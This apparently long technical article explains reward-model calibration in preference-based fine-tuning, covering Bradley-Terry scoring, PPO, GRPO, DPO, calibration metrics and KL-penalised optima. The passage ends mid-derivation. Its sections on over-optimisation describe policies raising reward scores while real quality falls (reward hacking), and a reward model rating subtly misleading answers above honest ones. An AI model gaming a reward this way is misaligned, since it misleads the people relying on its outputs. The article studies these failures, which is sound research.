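# Reward-Model Calibration and the Stability of Preference-Based Fine-Tuning

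## How do human preferences become scores, and how do scores train a model?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a language model so that its answers suit people better. It uses comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. In the older method, a second network called the reward model learns from many comparisons to give any answer a single number, its score, and an algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A newer method fits the language model to the comparisons directly, without a reward model. Either kind of training can break down, or can raise the scores while the answers get worse. One proposed remedy is to calibrate the scores, which roughly means making their size as well as their order agree with what people prefer.

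The older form is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and ChatGPT made it famous. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he is still revising, treats it as one part of today's post-training, alongside supervised instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reward models matter most where no program can check the answer, such as when judging whether an explanation is clear.

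### From comparisons to scores

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (OpenAI, 2022) describes the pipeline for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. It begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which hired labellers write good answers to a set of prompts and the language model learns to reproduce them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes this step as imitation, since the model copies examples of good answers without anyone having to state what makes them good. The later steps try to recover that unstated standard. They assume that a person's aims can be expressed as a function from answers to numbers, and that a neural network can approximate that function.

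In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. After supervised fine-tuning, engineers keep a frozen copy of the model, called the *reference policy*, and measure all later drift from it.

Labellers next compare responses to the same prompt. For example, prompt x might be "Why does bread go stale?" Response A explains that the starch in the crumb slowly recrystallises and stiffens the loaf, and that freezing slows this down. Response B says that bread dries out. A labeller prefers A, so A is the chosen response, y_w (w for "winner"), and B is the rejected response, y_l. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. In Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues,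 2022), crowdworkers saw two responses at every turn of a conversation. The labellers who produced OpenAI's training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so it makes sense to treat a preference as the share of people who would pick A.

The reward model turns the choices into numbers. Usually it is itself a language model, minus the last layer, which predicts the next token, and with a small linear layer in its place. In the design of *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) the score is the single number that comes out at the response's last token. To connect scores with choices, most developers assume the Bradley-Terry model:

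P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ, the sigmoid, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the difference between the two scores, called the *reward gap*, equals the log odds of the preference. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The gap is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that about 82 people in 100 would choose A.

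Training minimises the following loss, averaged over all pairs:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The loss is 0.20 for the bread pair. It would be 0.69 if the two scores were equal and 1.70 if they were swapped. Each training step pushes the scores apart in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice, which is 0.18 for the bread pair and 0.5 for a tie. The push weakens as the gap widens but never reaches zero.

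Now add 100 to both scores. They become 102.0 and 100.5, the gap is still 1.5, and the forecast, the loss and the push are all what they were. In general, for any quantity c(x) that depends on the prompt alone,

(r(x, y_w) + c(x)) − (r(x, y_l) + c(x)) = r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l).

Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so c can be 100 for the bread question and −7 for a question about tax without changing the loss. Training therefore never fixes the zero point of the scores. If the bread answer scores 2.0 and the tax answer 3.0, the loss gives no reason to call the tax answer better. The spread of the scores does affect the loss. Doubling both bread scores would raise the forecast from 82% to 95%, which the labellers' choices can show to be wrong.

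Developers who need a zero point set one by hand. OpenAI's team shifted the InstructGPT scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that responses from the starting policy averaged 0. Each shift adds the same constant to every score from a reward model, so any offset between the bread prompt and the tax prompt remains.

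### Three uses of a score

The original use is reinforcement learning. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts probability towards those that score well. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and over the policy's own responses, is

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference policy. The average of the log ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two coincide. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. If training has made response A four times as probable as it was under the reference policy, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × log 4, or 0.14, and A earns 1.86 in place of 2.0. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual reasons for the penalty: it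 holds the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) puts the same restraint as a budget, with the policy free to maximise the score so long as its KL divergence stays below a limit K.

In principle, the missing zero point does not change which policy is best under this objective. Adding a constant c(x) shifts the scores of all responses to prompt x by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. Rafailov and colleagues state the general result that reward functions differing only by a function of the prompt have the same best policy. In practice, though, algorithms have to find that policy from noisy samples, which they do by comparing each score with a baseline.

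Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, gets its baseline from another network, the value function, which predicts the reward still to come at each token. A response's *advantage* is the reward it earned minus this prediction. If the value function predicts 1.2 on the bread prompt, then A has an advantage of 0.8 and B of −0.7, leaving the KL penalty aside. PPO raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. It usually takes several steps on the same batch of responses, and it uses clipping to limit how far those steps change the policy. The algorithm tracks the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once the ratio has moved beyond 1 ± ε, upwards for a positive advantage or downwards for a negative one, the token stops contributing to the update.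 With ε at 0.2, a token in A that started at a probability of 0.10 stops contributing once its probability passes 0.12. Unlike the KL penalty, which measures total drift from the reference policy, clipping measures only the change since the batch was sampled.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which came out of the DeepSeekMath work, needs no value function. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is

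(its score − the group's mean score) / (the group's standard deviation + δ).

Suppose the model gives four responses to the bread prompt, with scores of 2.0 (A), 0.5 (B), 1.0 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.61, so A has an advantage of about 1.6 and B of about −0.8. *OR Else* (2026) gives a version with a small constant δ, which prevents division by zero when all the scores in a group are nearly equal. Subtracting the mean exactly cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's scores. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scores' units, which can help or hurt. Standard GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but adds the KL term to the loss separately, whereas PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. Lambert adds that the KL penalty has become less common as attention has moved to problems with checkable answers, and that many recipes for reasoning models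 turn it off.

A much simpler way to use the scores is *best-of-N* sampling, in which the policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the top one. The policy's weights don't change. Only the order of the scores matters, so response A beats response B whether the gap between them is 1.5 or 0.01. Selection still shifts the distribution of answers that users receive. Gao and colleagues measure this shift as the KL divergence from the original policy, using the exact formula log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 0.64 for N = 4 and only 5.9 for N = 1,000. Developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected responses to make the effect of selection permanent.

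Scores can also replace human labels in new training pairs. The reward model scores two responses, and the higher-scoring one becomes the chosen response. Gao and colleagues labelled 100,000 comparisons this way with a large reward model and used them to train smaller ones. If response A has an 82% Bradley-Terry probability of being preferred, this rule chooses A every time, whereas a random draw with that probability would choose A 82 times in 100. As Gao and colleagues point out, the fixed rule discards the large model's degree of confidence. A pair with a score gap of 0.01 gets the same kind of label as a pair with a gap of 5.

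### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs with no reward model in between. They began from a known result, that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution:

π_best(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its score. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is a sum over every possible response, which makes it very expensive to estimate, and for that reason the formula is of little direct use. Solving it for the reward gives

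r(x, y) = β log(π_best(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term now depends on the prompt alone. It is a c(x) like the ones above, and in the Bradley-Terry model it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy in training and the reference policy:

−log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

This is the reward-model loss with β log(π/π_ref), the *implicit reward*, in place of the score. Suppose training has made A four times as probable as it was under the reference policy and B half as probable, with β again at 0.1. The implicit rewards are 0.14 and −0.07, the gap is 0.21, and the predicted probability that people prefer A is 55%. The loss is 0.59, a little below the 0.69 at which every pair starts. Each step raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, and the step is larger when the implicit rewards favour the wrong response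 more strongly.

An implicit reward of zero means that the policy and the reference policy give the response the same probability, and does not indicate the response's quality. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas PPO and GRPO keep scoring new responses from the policy as it changes.

### What counts as instability

Engineers call a training run unstable for several different reasons, and a method that fixes one problem may not fix another. It helps to define each problem by a measurable quantity.

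*Oscillation and divergence* show up in plots of the average reward, the KL divergence from the reference policy and the gradient norm, which measures the overall size of the update implied by the loss at each step. These curves move smoothly in a steady run but swing, spike or grow without limit in an unsteady one. Lambert notes that researchers watch the KL divergence closely because a very large value can mean a bug or a broken model. These problems may also appear in the generated text as repeated phrases, sudden changes of language or strings of special characters.

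*Over-optimisation* is harder to spot, since the training curves can look perfect. The reward model's score keeps rising while quality by an independent measure rises for a time and then falls. The policy really has become better at earning the score, but the score no longer reflects what people wanted. This differs from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Detecting over-optimisation requires a second measure of quality. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model that had labelled the training data and so counted as the truth. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained one reward model on each half, optimised the policy against one and looked for the point where the two models' scores diverged. DPO has no separate reward model whose score could climb, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization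 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same rise and fall in how often GPT-4 judged the policy's answers better than the dataset's own. All these studies track quality against KL divergence, because a policy that has hardly changed has had no chance to over-optimise.

*Loss of earlier skills* means that the policy gets worse at things the starting model could do. OpenAI saw regressions on public language benchmarks after training InstructGPT with PPO, and tried to repair them by mixing in some of the original pretraining objective. Bai and colleagues found this loss, which they call an "alignment tax", in their smaller models. Researchers can measure it by running the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning.

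*Likelihood displacement* is a fall in the probability of the chosen response during preference training. It can happen with losses like DPO's, which depend only on the chosen response's lead over the rejected one. In the example above, A became four times as probable and B half as probable, so A gained on B by a factor of eight. If A had instead fallen to half its original probability and B to a sixteenth, A would have gained by the same factor and the DPO loss would be the same, even though the preferred answer had become less likely. The lost probability would have gone to other responses, which no labeller compared. Plotting the log-probability of the chosen responses, alongside the gap between chosen and rejected responses, makes this detectable.

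*Sensitivity to seed and settings* can be seen only by comparing runs. The seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the order of the data. A fragile method gives good results with one seed or learning rate and poor results with another seed or a slightly different learning rate. For any new base model, Lambert recommends trying about ten learning rates over a wide range, then a narrower sweep, then several seeds on the best few settings. He also distinguishes this variation from noise in the evaluation. Testing the same model repeatedly averages out evaluation noise, but only retraining it with different seeds shows how much the outcome depends on the seed. Comparing two methods with one run each therefore leaves that dependence unknown.

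## What does it mean for a reward model's scores to be calibrated?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A reward model also makes forecasts, such as an 82% chance that a person will prefer answer A about bread to answer B. If the model is calibrated, people choose the higher-scored answer in about 82% of the pairs that receive this forecast. This property is called *probability calibration*, and it is what statisticians usually mean by "calibration".

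Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that "calibration" has several senses in work on RLHF. The differences matter because a correction that achieves one kind of calibration can leave another unchanged or even destroy it.

### What the word can refer to

Probability calibration in the Bradley-Terry sense depends on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to both scores does not affect it, but stretching the gap does. Some developers also want a single score to equal the probability that an answer is good. *SWE-RM* (2025), which describes a reward model for software-engineering agents, uses this stricter definition, under which 70% of all attempts that score 0.7 should succeed. A standard reward model is not guaranteed to have this property, because training never fixes the zero point of its scores.

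*Scale calibration* concerns whether equal scores mean equal quality across prompts. A developer who sets one quality threshold for all prompts assumes they do, but training on pairs that share a prompt cannot ensure this. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not limit comparisons to a single prompt. If labellers also compared the bread answer with the tax answer, the constants for the two prompts would no longer cancel, and training could determine the offset between them.

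Other papers calibrate scores to a stated target. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a response's rank among the reference policy's own responses to the prompt, so a response better than 90% of them should score 0.9. The paper tested this on 10 random prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, scoring 100 responses to each and plotting score against rank. For most prompts the scores didn't match the ranks, and the size of the error differed from prompt to prompt. *CHARM* (2025) calibrates reward models with scores from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. Cal-DPO, a variant of DPO, sets a target value for the implicit reward.

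A reward model has *tail calibration* if the responses it scores highest for a prompt are in fact better than average. This is what matters to someone who samples 100 responses and keeps the top-scored one. Those 100 responses form 4,950 pairs, and only 99 of those pairs, or 2%, include the top response. A reward model can therefore predict preferences well for nearly every pair and still score a fluent but wrong answer highest.

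*Sequence likelihood calibration* (SLiC) has least to do with forecasting. It trains a language model to assign higher likelihoods to better responses, and its later form, SLiC-HF, takes the ordering from human feedback. The SLiC-HF loss penalises the model unless the chosen response's log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by a set margin. With a margin of 1, log-probabilities of −40 for the chosen response and −42 for the rejected one are far enough apart. The loss does not require the difference of 2 to correspond to any particular share of people preferring the chosen response.

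The table below shows what each kind of calibration compares, and whether it still holds after each of three changes to the scores. A shift adds a different constant to the scores for each prompt. A stretch multiplies all scores by one positive number. A monotone change applies any one increasing function to all scores.

| Kind of calibration | What it compares | Shift per prompt | Stretch | Any monotone change |
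|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, for pairs | Forecast from the gap with the share of people who agree | Survives | Lost | Lost |
| Probability, for single answers | Score with the share of answers that are good | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Scale, across prompts | Equal scores on different prompts with equal quality | Lost | Survives | Survives |
| Scale, against a target | Score with its target value or rank | Lost | Lost | Lost |
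| Tail | Quality of the top-scored responses with the average | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Sequence likelihood | Order of likelihoods with order of preference | Survives | Survives | Survives |

"Lost" describes the general case, but stretching a miscalibrated model's scores may happen to improve its calibration. The last two rows depend only on how the scores rank responses to one prompt, so rescaling the scores does not affect them.

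### Reliability diagrams, ECE and the Brier score

To test probability calibration, researchers use human-labelled pairs that the reward model did not train on. For each pair, they record the model's predicted probability, between 0.5 and 1, that the person chose the response the model favours. They group pairs with similar predictions into bins and plot each bin's average prediction against the share of pairs in which the person did choose that response. The points on this plot, called a *reliability diagram*, lie on the diagonal if the model is calibrated and below it if the model is overconfident.

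This test fails if the researcher always subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's, because the chosen response wins by definition and the observed win rate is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by counting each pair in both orders, once as a win and once as a loss, so the left half of its diagrams mirrors the right.

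The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |average forecast − observed rate|.

Take 1,000 pairs that fall into three bins. The last column concerns a possible repair, which comes below.

| Forecast | Pairs | People agreed | Difference | Contribution to ECE | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 400 | 58% | 0.02 | 0.008 | 1.3 |
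| 0.80 | 400 | 72% | 0.08 | 0.032 | 1.5 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 81% | 0.14 | 0.028 | 2.0 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.068. Thies and colleagues give 0.1 as an example of a high value for pairs, so this model is mediocre. It is also overconfident in every bin, most of all in the highest-confidence bin.

With 400 pairs, an observed rate of 58% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the difference in the lowest bin could be sampling noise. The 14-point difference in the top bin is about five standard errors, which is too large to be noise. ECE adds up absolute differences, so noise tends to push it upwards. Its value also depends on where the researcher draws the bins.

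Pooling can also hide errors. Suppose that half the pairs at 0.80 concern mathematics, where people agree with the model 70% of the time, and half concern chat, where they agree 90% of the time. Agreement across the bin is 80%, so the bin contributes nothing to the ECE, even though the forecast is ten points too high for mathematics and ten points too low for chat.

A low ECE does not show that a model is informative either. In the example, people agreed with the model's favourite in 68.2% of all pairs. Suppose a developer threw the gaps away, kept only the model's choice and forecast 0.682 every time. The ECE would be zero. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), on reward models that grade reasoning step by step, warns that measures based on bins can reward this kind of collapse, and sets beside them the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where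 the outcome is 1 if the person agreed and 0 if not:

Brier = average of (forecast − outcome)².

The example model has a Brier score of 0.2155, slightly better than the constant forecast's 0.2169. If the model kept its three bins but moved the forecasts to 0.58, 0.72 and 0.81, its score would fall to 0.2089. That is still well above zero, because people disagree and the next labeller's choice can't be predicted with certainty. The Brier score therefore reflects both miscalibration, which adds 0.0066 here, and how well the forecasts separate clear pairs from doubtful ones. Two models' Brier scores are comparable only if they are computed on the same pairs.

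### What one temperature can repair

The usual correction for overconfidence is *temperature scaling*. A developer divides every reward gap by one number T, the temperature, before applying the sigmoid:

forecast = σ(gap / T).

A T above 1 pulls forecasts towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on held-out pairs. Dividing the gaps by T is the same as dividing every score by T, so it doesn't change the order of the responses, the model's accuracy or the winner of best-of-N.

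In the example, a forecast of 0.60 comes from a gap of 0.405, and the observed 58% corresponds to a gap of 0.323. The ratio of the two, about 1.3, is the temperature that would calibrate this bin. The same calculation gives 1.386 / 0.944, or about 1.5, for the middle bin and 2.944 / 1.450, or about 2.0, for the top one, so no single temperature calibrates all three. With T at 1.5, the forecasts become 0.57, 0.72 and 0.88, and the ECE falls from 0.068 to 0.020, but the top bin is still overconfident by almost seven points. With T at 2.0, the top bin is calibrated, but the other two become underconfident and the ECE is 0.034.

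Using a different temperature for each size of gap can produce inconsistent corrections, because gaps between scores have to add up. Suppose response A scores 1.386 above B, and B scores 1.386 above C, so that A scores 2.772 above C, a forecast of 0.94. The correction for the middle bin would shrink the two smaller gaps to about 0.94 each, putting A ahead of C by 1.89, but the correction for the top bin would reduce A's lead over C to about 1.4. No three scores can match both corrections. A developer can still correct the forecasts one pair at a time, but the results no longer come from one score per response, which is what reinforcement learning needs.

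Some researchers build a temperature into the preference model from the start. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) multiplies the scores by a constant that represents how reliably the annotator picks the better option. Its experiments use simulated control tasks rather than language models, but the formula is the same. Fixing the constant does not by itself calibrate a neural reward model, because if the constant is halved, the network can compensate by doubling its scores.

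### Why reward models become overconfident

Reward models can err in either direction, but the way developers train them favours overconfidence. The number of labels per pair has much to do with it. Suppose that ten people compared the bread answers and seven chose A. With g as the gap, their choices contribute

−7 log σ(g) − 3 log σ(−g)

to the loss. This is smallest at g = log(7/3), or 0.85, which is a forecast of exactly 70%. If the dataset holds only one person's choice, and that person chose A, the contribution is −log σ(g), which keeps falling however large g becomes. Nothing in that pair reveals that three people in ten would have disagreed. Only similar pairs, in which other labellers chose the other way, can hold the gap back.

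Collecting several judgements does not help if the developer then merges them into one label. The Bradley-Terry models in *Diverging Preferences* (2024) learned from merged labels, as is common. After a majority vote, a three-to-two split yields the same training example as a unanimous vote of five.

Disagreement among labellers also limits how confident a good model should be. If a share p of labellers prefers A, two labellers picked at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². OpenAI's labellers agreed 73% of the time, which corresponds to a p of 0.84. So if all pairs were equally clear, even a perfect forecaster would match a single labeller's choice only 84% of the time, and less often if some pairs are clearer than others. A reward model whose forecasts on such data average 0.9 must be overconfident. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* relates the rate of correct labels to the annotator's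 ability and to how far apart the two responses are, so close pairs have the noisiest labels.

A reward model's scores are always calibrated to particular people's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, observes that two reasonable annotators may disagree, so disagreement is not always error. It also observes that a labeller may reward confidence even when an answer is wrong. In that case, a reward model can be perfectly calibrated to its labellers and still misjudge which answer is correct.

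The remaining cause is the shape of the loss. A training set is *separable* if the model can rank every pair in it correctly, which a large network can often achieve by memorising. Once it has done so, scaling up all the scores lowers the loss on every pair. The loss is 0.20 at a gap of 1.5, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.002 at a gap of 6. No finite scale minimises the loss, so the gaps grow until training stops. Suppose this model is right on 80% of new pairs, with gaps of the same size throughout. As the gap grows from 1.5 to 3 to 6, its average loss on those pairs rises from 0.50 to 0.65 to 1.20, while its accuracy stays at 80%. A developer can therefore detect the problem from the held-out loss but not from accuracy alone.

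Training on each pair only once limits this effect, because the model has no second chance to memorise a label. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic typically trained this way, which may help explain their results.

### Anthropic's measurement in 2022

Bai and colleagues checked whether their scores could be trusted as forecasts before using them as rewards. They grouped held-out pairs by score gap, plotted how often crowdworkers had preferred the higher-scored response, and drew the sigmoid curve over the results. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely. A model trained on a mixture of helpful and harmless data was slightly underconfident, meaning that crowdworkers agreed with it a little more often than its score gaps implied. The natural correction would be to divide the scores by a temperature a little below 1. Bai and colleagues don't explain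 the difference between the models in their discussion of calibration. The conflict between the two kinds of data may have compressed the gaps, since a model trained on one does much worse than chance on the other, but this is a guess.

Bai and colleagues concluded from the good fit that if a policy trained with reinforcement learning robustly reaches a given reward, people should prefer it to a reference model at a predictable rate. For instance, if the policy scored about 1.0 higher than the reference model on every prompt, people would choose it about 73% of the time. They said this holds only if the people resemble the crowdworkers and the scores stay within the range that the calibration test covered. Reinforcement learning tends to push scores above that range. Bai and colleagues also found that their reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, so a higher reward need not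 mean a better answer.

When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They suggest that this happened because good responses are harder to tell apart and rarer in the training data, and because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. The last effect would lower accuracy even in a perfectly calibrated model, which would forecast close to 50% for such pairs, so the fall in accuracy is compatible with good calibration. Their split-data experiment, in which the two reward models' scores diverged, is stronger evidence.

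Calibration gives only a narrow guarantee. When Anthropic's researchers tested their reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it was right 86% of the time but made three errors with high confidence. In each, the better answer admitted ignorance and the worse one was well written but subtly misleading. The researchers had written the text in the worst case by hand, and they suspected that the model misjudged it because the model's training data contained only responses from language models.

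They also saw no good reason to use the score itself as the reward, and did so because earlier work had. They thought heavier penalties for bad behaviour might be better. A calibrated gap between two scores gives the log odds that one response is preferred to the other, but a developer may have reason to maximise something else.

### Measurements of current reward models

Recent papers report calibration errors from under 3% to over 45%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they measure.

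*RewardUQ* contains the closest successor to Anthropic's test. It trained models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters with several methods of estimating uncertainty. For two representative starting models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, all the methods had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from 0.5. These results may overstate how well calibrated reward models are in ordinary practice, because the selection procedure admitted only settings with an ECE under 0.05 on validation data, a filter that an ordinary developer selecting for accuracy does not apply.

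*WildReward* (2026), whose reward models learn from people's everyday conversations with chatbots, reports an ECE of 2.76% on the RM-Bench benchmark. This is the error after Platt scaling, which fitted σ(a × gap + b) on half the data before the ECE was measured on the other half. The result shows that a simple formula can turn the gaps into good forecasts, but it doesn't show how good the raw forecasts were. The constant b is also awkward for preference pairs, because unless it is zero, the forecasts for "A beats B" and "B beats A" do not add up to 1.

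Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry models on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four responses, one of them correct. They turned the four scores into probabilities of being the best response. Models with a lower ECE also tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions, perhaps because a small error there ruins an otherwise good answer. The ECE values need checking before anyone relies on them, because the printed formula divides each raw score by the sum of the four without first exponentiating. For the four bread answers, with scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0.5, it gives A a probability of 0.50, but adding 100 to every score changes this to 0.25. The standard formula, which exponentiates first, gives 0.55 both times. If the ECE was computed with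 the printed formula, it depends partly on each model's arbitrary zero point.

Thies and colleagues prove that calibration in predicting which of two responses people prefer does not imply calibration in predicting which of several they rank first, or the reverse. Suppose people rank three responses in all six possible orders equally often, but a model assigns a probability of one-third to the order 1-2-3, one-third to 3-2-1 and one-twelfth to each of the others. The model correctly gives even odds for every pair, but it gives response 2 a one-in-six chance of ranking first when the true rate is one in three.

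In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the reward model forecasts whether an answer is bad, normal or good. A baseline built on Qwen-2.5-32B had an expected calibration error of 26.7% on RewardBench, while the paper's two specially trained models of the same size had errors of 10.6% and 5.2%. Accuracy also rose, from 70% for the baseline to 81% and 91%, so the comparison cannot separate better calibration from better accuracy.

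In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), who work for FuturixAI, tested their company's own judge model against others. They applied the sigmoid to single scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had trained on 26 million preference pairs. The result predicted 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47, with an ECE of 0.455. This is a sound warning to developers who read such scores as probabilities of correctness, but it is not a fair test of the model's preference forecasts, because the sigmoid of a single Bradley-Terry score is not a probability. When Agnihotri and Kapoor gave every method 100 labels for calibration, the Skywork model had a much better Brier score than their own on RM-Bench (0.079 against 0.160), but a worse one when judging whether single sampled answers were correct (0.217 against 0.184).

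## Why does the scale of the scores matter in reinforcement learning?

An overconfident reward model can rank every response correctly and still lead reinforcement learning to the wrong policy. The training objective subtracts a KL penalty from the score, so the size of the gap between two responses' scores matters as well as which score is higher. The exact solution of that objective, which is also the starting point for DPO, shows how much the size of the gap affects the policy.

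### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

J(π) = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) ].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms merge into one logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ).

Dividing π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) by its sum, Z, turns it into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

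With Z · π*(y) in the denominator of the logarithm, the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is at its minimum only when π equals π*, so π* is the one best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result, which researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered, to work on control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007.

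Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as an update of beliefs. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) is the evidence that the scores supply. Dividing the formula for response A by the formula for response B removes Z and leaves the update in terms of odds:

π*(A) / π*(B) = (π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

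The best policy depends on the scores only through the reward gaps between responses, divided by β. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores therefore does not change the best policy, and doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

### What a twofold error does

Suppose the reference policy gives A and B a probability of 50% each, A scores 1 point higher than B, and β is 0.5. The odds of A become exp(1/0.5), or 7.4 to 1, so its probability rises to 88%. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is then 0.33 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the reward model overstates the gap as 2 points, the probability of A rises to 98% and the KL divergence to 0.60 nats.

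If a reward model's scores are calibrated as probabilities, a gap of 1 between responses A and B means that the odds of a person preferring A are exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1. When the KL penalty weight β is 1, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds by these preference odds. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce A or B, the new policy chooses A over B 73% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer it. When β is 0.5, the policy uses the square of the preference odds instead. If the scores are too spread out, a developer who chooses β on this basis gets a policy that favors the higher-scoring response more strongly than intended.

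The damage in this example is modest. Measured with the true gap, the objective is 0.72 at the best policy, 0.68 at the policy that puts 98% on A, and 0.50 with no training. Overstating the gap does more harm when the reward model favours the wrong response. A gap of 1 in the wrong direction puts 88% of the probability on the worse response, and a gap of 2 puts 98% there.

If the reward model doubled every score gap, the developer could double β and recover the intended policy. But no single β can correct overconfidence that varies across prompts. Suppose the model doubles the gaps on mathematics prompts but gets the gaps on chat prompts right. With β at 0.5, the policy chooses the better mathematics answer 98% of the time and the better chat answer 88% of the time, as intended. Raising β to 1 brings mathematics back to 88% but lowers chat to 73%. In effect, each prompt has its own β, equal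 to the nominal β divided by the factor by which the reward model stretches that prompt's scores. Developers usually watch the average KL divergence, but they cannot detect this problem from it because it combines prompts where the policy has moved too far with prompts where it has moved too little.

Without a KL penalty, the scale of the scores doesn't affect the optimal policy. Korbak and colleagues point out that this policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring response, however small its lead. They add that this collapse would happen even if the scores captured human preferences perfectly. Many reasoning recipes turn the penalty off and rely on training stopping before the collapse, so the course of training matters more for them than the optimal policy.

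### From the ideal policy to a real training run

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between having the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the target. Stretching the scores causes the first failure. The second is always present to some degree because, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes, PPO and GRPO optimise substitutes that only approximate the KL-penalised objective.

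Two runs with the same ideal solution can still produce policies of different quality. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows this in an experiment with reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the reference policy and training continues. Each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so k full stages should give the same policy as a single run with β/k. The two methods reached equivalent reward-model scores, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with the lower β.

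A per-prompt offset is harmless in the ideal solution but can do harm along the way. A policy-gradient algorithm samples a response and changes the weights in the direction that raises the response's log-probability, multiplied by its score or advantage. If c is a constant added to every score for the prompt, its average contribution is

c · Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = c · Σ ∇π(y) = c · ∇1 = 0,

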